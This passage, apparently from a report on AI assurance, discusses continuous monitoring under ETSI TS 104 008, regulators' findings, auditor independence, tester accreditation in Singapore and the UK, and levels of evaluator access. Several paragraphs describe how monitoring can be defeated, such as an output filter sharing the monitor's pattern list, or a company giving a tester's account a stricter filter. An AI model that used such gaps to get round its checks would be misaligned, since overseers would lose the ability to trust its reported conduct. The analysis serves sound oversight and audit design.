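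Some large financial institutions have neither continuous monitoring nor contracts that require them to be notified of changes. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed how a group of the largest ones used AI. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) reported that they relied on point-in-time and sample-based assurance, which it considered "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly reveal drift, bias or failed controls. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, and their work often lagged behind deployment.

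APRA also found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification. A bank without such terms may never hear about an event that should trigger a review of its supplier's model. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations.

APRA now expects institutions to assess risks before deployment and throughout a system's life. Monitoring should be continuous and proportionate to how critical the use is. A bank's tool for summarising meetings would presumably need less monitoring than one that helps decide on loans. APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action against institutions that fail to manage AI risks adequately, and will pursue enforcement where appropriate.

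The letter reports a supervisor's observations, but it doesn't count the institutions with each weakness or describe failures that continuous monitoring would have caught. It also treats objections to point-in-time methods and to sampling as one, though they need different answers. Point-in-time methods go out of date, which can be fixed by repeating them. Sampling is unavoidable when measuring anything like a leakage rate, and a monitor that reads a selection of each day's drafts is also sampling. The remedy for weak sampling is a larger or more representative sample. APRA's description of models that "learn" and "adapt" also fits the support assistant poorly, since an LLM doesn't normally change through use. Its behaviour changes mainly because people update the model or the parts around it, and they could often tell somebody when they do.

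### How ETSI's continuous assessment works

The most detailed published method for continuous assurance of AI is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). ETSI is one of three official European standards organisations. ETSI (2026) presented the method in its launch statement of 27 January as a way to support the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. The Act doesn't prescribe this method, but ETSI expects that future European standards will probably require continuous assessment.

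The first step is *scoping*, in which the company that provides the AI system collects every requirement that applies to the system into a document called the Conformity Specification. These requirements range from laws and standards to internal policies and customers' demands, which could include the retailer's 0.5% limit. If requirements conflict, law takes precedence over harmonised standards (European standards that turn legal requirements into technical detail), and these take precedence over industry practice and internal policy.

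*Operationalisation* turns these requirements into something that software can measure. The company works through a chain of definitions:

1. It names the quality dimensions at stake, such as privacy.
2. It lists the risks under each dimension.
3. It derives specific requirements from the risks and states how often to check each one.
4. It chooses metrics with units and, where there is a pass mark, justifies the threshold.
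5. It defines how to measure each metric, preferably without human involvement.

The company must also identify sources of uncertainty in the measurements, including chance variation in the AI system and in any AI that does the measuring. The result is the Operationalization Specification, a file that documents these choices and configures the monitoring software. Stakeholders review and approve it before monitoring starts.

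An assessment under the specification can also use other companies' results. The software company's monitor could query the foundation model developer's system for the model's current conformity status and include the answer in its own assessment. ETSI calls this a "chain of assurance". It would save the software company some work, provided the developer published such a status.

The *continuous loop* then has four steps:

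1. Software gathers evidence, such as logs and outputs, and computes the metrics.
2. It compares each result with the threshold and records any deviation as a finding.
3. It updates the system's conformity status and produces a report that links each result to a requirement and to the evidence.
4. The company corrects any faults, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

A cycle can start on a planned trigger, such as a date or a system update, or on a warning sign, such as drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. It also runs whenever the company deploys a new model. ETSI's method includes both periodic and event-triggered checks, and differs from older practice mainly in automating them. Whether a reworded system prompt starts a cycle depends on the triggers the company defines.

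The company chooses one of three paths for the report. In *self-assessment*, the company reviews its own report and records its own status. In *third-party assessment*, it gives the report and evidence to an independent body, possibly through an automated connection, and that body reaches its own conclusion. In *certification*, an accredited body audits the evidence and issues a certificate. If that body receives a constant feed of data, the certificate can become a "living certificate" that software renews or revokes. The company is then liable for supplying honest evidence without interruption, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly.

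On all three paths, the company under assessment defines the scope, leads the operationalisation and runs the measurements. Any outside body involved checks the company's work, much as an accountant does in an attestation engagement. A retailer that sees the word "conformant" should therefore ask which path was used, because the self-assessment path does not require outside review.

*Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the method from high-risk AI systems to general-purpose models like the one inside the support assistant. The software would keep a declaration of conformity continuously valid and check the model's capabilities as well as its risks. Großmann chairs ETSI's working group on AI.

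### A pass at 0.3% and a fail at 0.27

ETSI's first worked example is an invented company, ACME, whose assistant reads customers' support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. The main risk is that personal data ends up in the assistant's output or logs, so ACME requires that neither contain readable personal data. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which software detects such data, and the limit is 0.5%. Every week and at each deployment, one program looks for names and another for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. ACME keeps the evidence for 180 days. The report for July 2025 gives a value of 0.3%, marks the requirement as passed and declares the system "conformant".

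The report excerpt gives no sample size, so a reader can't tell whether 0.3% is safely below 0.5%. Three detections in 1,000 drafts and 12 in 4,000 both give 0.3%, but only the larger sample would support that conclusion, and only just. Under ETSI's rules, companies should document uncertainty, for instance with a confidence interval, yet the model report gives only a single number to compare with the limit.

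The way the metric is defined can also hide problems. If ACME pools drafts and log entries, a month with 100,000 clean log entries and 2,000 drafts would pass even if 400 of the drafts (20%) contained personal data, because the combined rate would be 0.39%. Averaging over a month can hide a bad week. Three weeks at 0.1% and a fourth at 0.9%, with equal traffic, average 0.3%.

A detector of personal data also doesn't measure leaks, which are what the retailer cares about. If Maria is the customer, "Dear Maria" and a reply confirming her own address both contain personal data, but neither is a leak. The January test avoids this problem because any planted number in a draft must belong to somebody else. Production monitoring covers real tickets from real customers, so its results don't depend on whether a test store looked artificial. The software company therefore has good reason to use both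 planted numbers and production monitoring.

A status that updates every week will sometimes be wrong by chance. If the true leakage rate is a steady 0.3% and the monitor examines 1,000 drafts a week, it will find six or more leaks, and so report a failure, in about 8% of weeks, or roughly four times a year. An assistant with a true rate of 0.7%, which ought to fail, would pass in about 30% of weeks. Scanning all 7,000 drafts in a week reduces these error rates to about 0.2% and 2%. Automation makes such large samples practical, which may be a bigger advantage over a visiting auditor than speed.

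The second example shows a failure. Another invented company provides a model that forecasts a retailer's sales, and the risk is data drift, in which customers' behaviour moves away from the training data. The company measures drift daily with the population stability index, which sorts the data into categories and compares their shares in the training data and in recent data. If category *i* has a share of *q*ᵢ in the training data and *p*ᵢ in recent data, the index is the sum of (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) over all categories. For example, if a product group grew from half of all sales to three quarters, the index would be about 0.27.

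That is the value in ETSI's report, against a limit of 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is major drift. The index had been over the limit for three days in a row, and the status changed to "non-conformant (temporary)". The report, dated 7 August, includes a plan to retrain the model on recent data and adjust how it scales its inputs by 15 August.

Continuous assurance ought to work this way, because an annual audit might have missed the change for months. But the index shows only that the inputs have changed. Somebody has to compare the forecasts with actual sales to find out whether they have become much worse or barely worse. The excerpt also contains no instruction for the client for the eight days before the deadline, when it must still decide how much stock to order.

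### Whether monitoring still needs a point-in-time review

In May 2026, Brown responded to APRA's letter by arguing that continuous monitoring changes what point-in-time work examines but doesn't remove the need for it. If an LLM judges whether another LLM's drafts are safe, somebody has to establish that the judge works. Another LLM could check the judge, but then somebody would have to establish that this checker works too. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem and thinks the chain can end only with an independent professional who examines the evidence on a particular day.

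Brown therefore recommends a stack of three layers. The AI system, at the top, changes constantly. Monitoring, in the middle, tracks the system between reviews. At the bottom, a professional checks whether the metrics measure what they should, the thresholds are defensible and the company has the necessary skills. This review covers less ground than an audit of the whole system, changes less often and, according to Brown, can take only weeks. Brown sells this kind of review and cites ETSI's specification in support, so the specification's requirements are worth checking.

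Clause 5.1 supports the main point. ETSI separates trust in the method from trust in the results. The first comes from the initial approval of the Operationalization Specification, and the loop maintains the second. Stakeholders approve the specification once, and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. But ETSI defines "stakeholders" as anyone with an interest in the system, and they don't have to be independent or professional auditors. Brown also writes that the review should recur on a set schedule, "exactly as TS 104 008 contemplates", but clause 5.1 mentions only changes as a reason to repeat the approval.

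Clause 5.2 lists what a company must have before it starts: knowledge of the requirements, technical expertise, monitoring infrastructure, and the ability to manage risks and involve stakeholders. ETSI makes the company itself responsible for meeting these conditions and names no outside verifier. Brown nevertheless infers that a qualified person has to verify on a particular day that they are met, which would be sensible.

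Clause 6.3.3 requires the auditing party, where applicable, to "verify or formally accept" the scope and operationalisation. Brown reads this to mean that the third party takes responsibility for the specification. But under this wording an auditor could formally accept the company's choices without testing them, and on the self-assessment path the auditing party is the company itself.

ETSI's method starts with a point-in-time review, as Brown says, but it requires that review to be independent only on the third-party and certification paths, if at all. The case for independence therefore has to rest on Brown's own reasoning. That reasoning is strong, because nothing in the loop would reveal that the scanner had missed numbers with unusual spacing.

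The company can automate part of the check on its monitor. Every night, it could add drafts containing planted phone numbers to the scanner's input and count how many the scanner catches, which would reveal a broken scanner within a day. Somebody still has to choose the planted numbers, however, and if they are all in the standard format, the test won't reveal that the scanner misses other formats. The review can also go out of date. If customers start sending photographs of their delivery labels, a scanner that reads only text may need a new review even though neither the assistant nor the scanner has changed.

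Brown also concludes from APRA's finding about skills that an institution unable to carry out a credible point-in-time evaluation certainly can't design and run the monitoring to replace it. It could buy the monitoring from a vendor, but would then depend on another supplier's claims, which is the situation APRA criticised.

### Costs, and what monitoring leaves out

The costs of the three approaches fall at different times. Periodic assurance costs a fairly predictable amount per visit. An AIUC-1 assessment takes most organisations about four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and the quarterly tests are additional. The cost of event-triggered reviews depends on how often the company changes its product, so these reviews may discourage useful updates, including safety fixes. Continuous assurance costs most at the start, when the company must define metrics, build the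 infrastructure and obtain approval. After that, each additional scan is cheap, and one monitor can serve all fifty of the software company's customers.

People still have to read what the monitor flags. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean drafts, an assistant that never leaks will show a leak rate of 1% and fail a 0.5% limit every week. ETSI cites false alarms as one reason ACME's limit isn't zero. Raising the limit is a poor solution because it also lets real leaks through. At 1,000 drafts a day, somebody could read the ten or so flagged drafts and count only the real leaks, but a product with a million drafts a day would produce 10,000 flags.

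The larger risk is that a company monitors only what is easy to measure. ETSI's method partly encourages this. A source of requirements should enter the Conformity Specification only if the company can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously. During operationalisation, a company can also accept a risk instead of reducing it, which removes the risk from the assessment. ETSI requires the specification to cover the essential aspects of quality, but it doesn't explain what to do when one of them is hard to measure. For example, a program can't determine whether employees read the drafts before sending them, although it can count phone numbers.

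A status of "conformant" therefore means that the system met the requirements that remained after these steps. Before approving the specification, the retailer should ask for a list of the requirements and risks that the company left out, because afterwards the retailer may see little more than a dashboard. In ETSI's plan for sharing documents, the operator of an AI system receives dashboards and alerts, while the provider holds the full documentation.

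Monitoring can also lose its value once the company designs the product around it. If the output filter and the monitor use the same list of phone number patterns, the filter removes every number the monitor could detect. The measured leak rate then falls to almost zero, while numbers in other formats leak as often as before. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since reusing the list would look like good engineering. An outside tester with a different list would probably find the problem quickly.

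### Combining the three, with conditions for expiry

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic, event-triggered and continuous assurance, matching each to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing subjects such as governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review of whether the controls worked and the decisions were sound. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change daily, including configuration, user behaviour and responses from the model's public interface. A slow-changing subject may still need more frequent attention if a failure would be very harmful. A lead auditor would combine the evidence, so that a warning from the monitoring could prompt questions at the next in-depth review.

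For the support assistant, this might mean an annual audit of how the software company handles incidents and approves changes, a new leakage test after each model update, and a nightly scan of drafts, with planted numbers included to check that the scanner works. The annual audit should include Brown's review of the monitoring. It should also cover the properties the monitor can't measure, since no other part of the arrangement would.

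Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state which conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the system, and which changes require a new evaluation. If a condition fails, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone reviews the change. They compare this to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if its changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

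The January report on the assistant could carry conditions like these:

- The foundation model is the dated version that the firm tested.
- The system prompt, filters and list of tools match the recorded copies, apart from edits that passed an agreed regression test.
- The store of past tickets is no more than twice its size in January.
- The monitored leakage rate has stayed below 0.5%, with a stated sample size.
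- No leak has occurred of a kind that the test didn't cover.
- The date is before 31 December.

Software could check most of this list every night. A failed condition would mean that the January evidence no longer supported the claim, though the assistant might still be safe. The retailer would learn this the next morning instead of at the end of the contract.

It is difficult to set the conditions for suspending a certificate. If every prompt edit suspended it and the software company edited the prompt twice a week, the certificate would be suspended for most of the year and the retailer would learn to ignore the warnings. Brundage and colleagues caution auditors against overreacting for this reason. Looser conditions, such as allowing edits that pass a regression test, keep the certificate usable but make it depend on the quality of that test.

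The contract should also state what the retailer does when the certificate lapses. Until the auditor has reviewed the change, the retailer might have a second employee check every draft, switch off retrieval from past tickets, or go back to writing replies by hand. Without such a plan, the retailer would probably go on using the assistant as before, because it would still have tickets to answer.

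## Who may act as a third-party tester

When the certificate lapses, somebody outside the software company has to examine the change and decide whether the old conclusion still holds. That tester needs independence from the company, the competence to run and interpret the tests, and enough access to the system it is judging. Few candidates have all three. The software company's engineers know the assistant best, and NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) notes that a company assessing its own system benefits from its access to the relevant material. But the retailer can't treat those engineers as neutral. A university group that subscribes to the assistant is neutral and may be highly skilled, but it has no more access than any other customer.

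### Who pays the tester, and who chooses it

A tester is independent if it can report a bad result without losing anything. Separate ownership doesn't guarantee this. If the outside firm fails the assistant in January, the software company can hire a different firm next year. Brundage and colleagues say that fees should never depend on the result, but add that this rule isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings.

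A non-profit that charges no fee may still have a reason to soften its report, because developers of frontier models take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and evaluators need their goodwill to see the next model before its release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes in the US and the UK have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch, though the developers chose to take part in those tests too.

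The conflict is worse when the tester sells the company something else. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Because of the consulting, Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design. A firm that sold the software company its output filter in December and tested for leaks in January would have the same conflict, because it would have to report any missed phone numbers as a fault in its own product.

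In aviation, the US regulator delegated much of the outside tester's job to the manufacturer. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests certified 96% of the parts of the company's 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

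Even a tester with no financial ties to the company can mislead if the company controls what the tester examines and what others may read. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and sometimes nobody discloses who the evaluator was. Suppose the assistant's true leakage rate is 0.7%, above the retailer's limit of 0.5%, and the assistant passes a test of 1,000 drafts if five or fewer leak. A single test has about a 30% chance of wrongly passing it. If the software company hires three firms and publishes only the best result, the chance rises to about 66%, even though all three firms did the same honest, competent work.

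The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, by contrast says developers may engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The practical case for this is that a tester who arrives before the safeguards are finished will mostly find faults the developer was about to fix. But this approach lets the developer being tested decide which signals are meaningful.

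### Safeguards for independence, and objections to them

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' financial ties, and standard contract terms so that companies can't choose the most lenient auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2025), a US advocacy group, adds that auditors should disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. To prevent the trick with three firms, the contract would also have to require the software company to disclose every test it commissioned.

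Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A retailer that learns a tester earns half its income from the company whose software it tested still has to decide how far to discount the report. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of a New York law on frontier AI, argues that if developers choose their assessors, conflict-of-interest rules won't prevent the structural biases that caused serious failures in other sectors.

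Cooling-off periods make people wait between working for a developer and auditing it, in either order. The wait weakens old loyalties and the hope of a job offer. The objection is that few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full time on evaluating frontier AI. They suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who takes responsibility, instead of excluding them for years. Because a lead auditor could act as a front for the subcontractor, they also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Shares can also create a conflict of interest, and many experts hold equity in AI companies, some of it in private companies whose shares are hard to sell quickly. The proposal would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company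 they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs.

Another safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least eleven to stay below 10%, or seven to stay below 15%. A firm that tests customer support products could find that many, but a firm that audits only frontier developers might not. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other kinds of work.

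The more radical remedy is to change who pays. Insurers could fund the testing, as could the businesses that use the product, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but that applies only to losses they would have to cover. A leaked phone number that leads to no claim costs them nothing. A levy that the industry administers could give companies back some of the influence it was meant to remove. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on these funding arrangements is limited and recommend none of them, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a single clearinghouse to handle accreditation, funding and independence.

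The retailer could try a small version of this. If the software company's fifty customers each paid $1,000, they would have $50,000 to hire a tester that answered to them. But each customer would be tempted to let the others pay, since a leak rate is just as useful to a customer that contributed nothing. The group would also need the software company to cooperate.

Finally, an oversight body could check the auditors' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created after Enron, does for financial auditing in the US. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for frontier AI, with standards that governments approve. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. To keep the body from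 serving one government or industry, several governments could appoint its board members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing.

Such a body would probably take years to create, because it needs legislation. The PCAOB's record is also mixed. Its inspections have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking by financial auditors, but evidently haven't ended these problems. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, although several of their recommendations would restrict their own employers. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" about a White House agreement with AI companies. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it too would gain from stricter rules.

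### Competence and accreditation

A competent tester chooses a suitable method, carries it out properly and knows how far the results support the conclusion. An accounting firm might check every log and still treat ten drafts from the same ticket as ten independent results. A skilled red teamer might find five ways to extract a phone number but not know how to estimate how often ordinary customers will see one. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to combine several organisations' skills, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

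Buyers find it hard to judge whether a tester is competent. Singapore's Economic Development Board says there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm (EDB, 2026). Older professions deal with this problem through training, certificates, codes of conduct and membership bodies, which Groves and colleagues list as the usual elements of turning an occupation into a profession. Accreditation adds an outside check on the organisation itself, but only for a stated kind of work.

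Several international standards describe what an accreditation body should check:

| Standard | Applies to | What accreditation would tell the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The laboratory can produce valid results with the methods it was accredited for |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | The body makes certification decisions competently and impartially |
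| ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | Bodies that certify management systems | The body can audit how a company governs its AI |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the closest fit for a leakage test. It requires a laboratory to validate the methods it develops, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where possible, compare its results with those of other laboratories. Such a comparison would expose differences like the one between the Korean and Singaporean institutes' results for the same model. The laboratory must be impartial, but it doesn't have to be a third party. A manufacturer's own laboratory can gain accreditation, so the retailer would still have to ask who owns the laboratory.

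Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body can't certify a product that it designed or advised the client on, and the person who decides whether to grant the certificate can't be the one who evaluated the product. An equivalent rule for auditors would have barred Arthur Andersen from much of its work for Enron, which it both audited and advised.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for these certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. This accreditation shows that a certifier can check the software company's risk register and incident procedures, but not that it can count leaks.

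CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, now runs a narrower scheme that accredits firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. Generative AI is open to attacks that conventional security testers may never have met, such as hidden instructions in an input or manipulation of what the system retrieves. A CREST-accredited firm would be a sensible choice to attack the support assistant, but measuring how often the assistant leaks when nobody attacks it takes a different skill.

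### Singapore's accreditation of testing firms

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), run by AI Verify Foundation, on 18 May 2026. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reported that the launch was planned for the third quarter, but the programme opened slightly late, on 14 October. The first five accredited firms were PwC Singapore, Vulcan, Resaro, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). AI Verify Foundation (2026) had named six interested firms in May, and only Asenion was not in the first batch.

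AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out two kinds of assessment. A technical assessment checks the specific testing services that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. A company assessment then covers four points:

- good standing, which includes a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore
- financial sustainability
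- operational readiness and capacity
- whether the firm's declared business matches what it can actually do

The foundation charges no fee to apply or be accredited, which keeps the programme open to small specialist firms and removes one motive to accredit weak applicants. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which firms must apply for renewal. It covers only particular services. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every type of AI system.

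The published criteria don't include independence, although Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion said at an event in May that accreditation lets testing firms prove that "there is independence". In its launch notice, AI Verify Foundation credits the five firms with technical competency, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing, but not independence. A firm could apparently meet all these requirements while earning most of its income from one client or testing a filter that it had sold. The retailer should therefore treat AI TAP accreditation as evidence of competence and ask about conflicts of interest separately.

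The foundation acknowledges other limits. Accreditation doesn't certify that a tested system is safe. An assessment covers the system at the time of testing, not later updates. Risks from integration with other companies' systems may need separate attention, which could matter a great deal for the support assistant because it depends on another company's model.

The programme also has two aims that may conflict. The foundation wants to set a standard for good testing, and it wants the market to grow, so it offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers. If demand outgrew the supply of good testers, the foundation would have to choose between lowering its requirements and leaving customers without a tester. Annual renewal gives it a regular chance to raise those requirements instead.

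### The UK's decision to start with individuals

In September 2025, the UK government considered accrediting firms and decided to wait. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which it valued at £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market. The department's roadmap identified four barriers, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the first being a lack of standard benchmarks for the quality of assurance providers.

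The department considered three remedies, according to Burges Salmon, another law firm. Professional certification would register qualified individuals, process certification would approve particular ways of doing assurance, and accreditation would recognise whole firms. The department chose to start with professional certification. According to Tech Monitor, it rejected process certification for now as too complex, lengthy and expensive, and judged accreditation not yet viable.

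The chosen route starts with a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills, which should eventually lead to a professional certificate. BCS, the professional body for computing, expected the foundations to take the first year. The UK government also promised an innovation fund for new assurance methods. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the consortium has since begun to divide the work, with BCS leading on professional standards, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute (AISI) leading on innovation and measurement, and techUK, a trade association, leading an industry advisory group.

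The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of Keir Starmer's government, which held office from 2024 to 2026. The label does not mean the policy has been withdrawn, but it is unclear whether the new government will keep it.

Certifying individuals has the advantage that people can learn general skills, such as sampling and handling conflicts of interest, before anyone agrees on the right test for leaks. A code of ethics could also cover independence, which Singapore's criteria omit. But a qualified person may work for a firm with poor tools or too little time. Singapore avoided part of the British difficulty by accrediting firms for specific services, which requires only a reasonable guideline for each service rather than a general standard for AI assurance. Singapore's list of five firms is more useful to a retailer looking for a tester today, because the British certificate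 doesn't exist yet.

Brundage and colleagues propose both certifying individuals and accrediting organisations. Individuals would earn a basic certificate and could add specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would gain accreditation partly through their certified staff. People without a certificate could still do technical work in limited roles. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers, who already have many of the skills. In Europe, the think tank interface has called for the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for evaluators.

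### What each kind of access can support

Even a competent and independent tester can reach only the conclusions that its access allows. Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model, each including the one before, and a separate category for everything around the model. Brundage and colleagues define them as follows, and the right-hand column applies them to the support assistant.

| Access | What the tester can see | A claim it could support |
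|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | "At most 0.5% of drafts in our test contained a stranger's phone number" |
| Grey-box | Part of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or token probabilities | "The model came close to leaking in some drafts that were clean" |
| White-box | The model's weights, architecture and internal activity | "The model showed no internal signs of treating our tickets as a test" |
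| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents, and versions without safeguards | "The company tested the version it sells and deleted no failed runs" |

A tester with black-box access can measure a leakage rate, but may need tens of thousands of drafts to find very rare failures. A tester with grey-box access could check the token probabilities at the point where the model begins a phone number and see a 0.01% chance of the wrong number, even though the draft contained the right one. This works only at points the tester thinks to examine, and most providers of hosted models don't reveal these probabilities.

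White-box access raises a problem specific to applications, because the software company rents its model and can't show anyone the weights. The tester would also need the model developer's cooperation, or a report from somebody who had already examined the model. The software company can still show the tester its own prompts, filters, retrieval system and logs, where many of the causes of a leak are likely to be.

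Testers check claims about what a company did mainly through documents and interviews. Querying the model won't reveal whether someone removed the worst drafts from the December results, but the run logs might, or an engineer asked to explain why run 1,412 is missing. In comments on a Californian draft report, CDT (2025) cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits and that evaluators need information about training and deployment. The AI Assurance Levels follow the same logic, with deeper access at each level.

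According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators of frontier AI had only black-box access as of January 2026, often for a few weeks or less before a launch. They rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. Some had trouble even with black-box access, because providers limited how many queries they could send, updated the model halfway through an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version under heavy load without telling them. When a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, instead of leaving the gap unmentioned.

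Special access can spoil a test. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a developer notices misuse spread across several accounts needs ordinary accounts. If the software company can identify the tester's account, it could give that account a stricter filter than its customers have. A thorough tester might therefore examine the logs openly and run some of the tickets through an account in another name, with permission agreed in advance.

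### Confidentiality and legal protection

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A competitor could profit greatly from a leaked model, a criminal could use it to cause harm, and the retailer's past tickets contain personal data that a tester shouldn't copy. Brundage and colleagues borrow solutions from company mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's secrets in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and contracts could make them liable for leaks.

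Testers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them and make the test worthless. Companies often decline to promise not to do this. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that can run the tests without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with the PySyft system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

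Testers who work without an invitation face a different risk. A university researcher who poses as another customer to extract a phone number may be breaking the product's terms of service, and could lose the account or be sued. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer of foundation models that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and companies' policies often discouraged such work. The paper calls on lawmakers to create a "safe harbor" for good-faith research.

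Hired auditors may need protection too. An auditor whose honest report lowers a client's share price could be sued for far more than its fee, and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues support a safe harbor that would protect both groups from lawsuits and account suspensions, but only if they follow agreed testing rules, disclose weaknesses responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Developers could promise most of this in their own terms without waiting for a law.

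If the law excused an auditor who missed an obvious leak, and the software company escaped blame because the auditor had approved the product, the customer whose number leaked would have nobody to hold responsible.

### When testing protects the company more than the public

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. CDT says the law appears to cover too little to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

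The software company could do something similar with a report on phone numbers. Suppose passing an outside audit gave the company legal immunity, and the audit never looked for home addresses. A customer whose address was disclosed to a stranger might then be worse off than if there had been no audit, because the company would have a new legal defence. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but warn that broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

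This is an argument against immunity and narrow scope more than against outside testing. Even a narrow audit can add some information if it comes with no immunity and readers notice what it leaves out. But the information has to reach someone who can act on it. Miranda Bogen of CDT, who formerly led responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. She wants audits that can change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

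The retailer could use its contract to put some pressure on the software company by withholding payment after a failed test until the company has fixed the cause and the same tester has repeated the test. The people whose phone numbers are in the old tickets have no contract with the company and no say in choosing the tester, so they would need a regulator or a court to put pressure on the company for them.

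## What trials of third-party testing found

From February to May 2025, AI Verify Foundation and its parent body, IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to try out third-party testing. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), each application had to be live or intended for launch, the tester had to be a separate organisation, and the tests had to measure the application's behaviour instead of checking the company's procedures. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were in limited use and one was still in testing.

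The organisers chose to test applications rather than models because the same model can be acceptable in one product and dangerous in another. Invented facts are much less acceptable in a clinical tool than in an internal helpdesk. The organisers also wanted the tests to cover failures in the other parts of an application.

The 17 case studies published by AI Verify Foundation and IMDA are good evidence of how outside testers work but weak evidence of how safe the applications were, because the two organisations did not ask to see the test results.

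### Choosing the risks and finding the data

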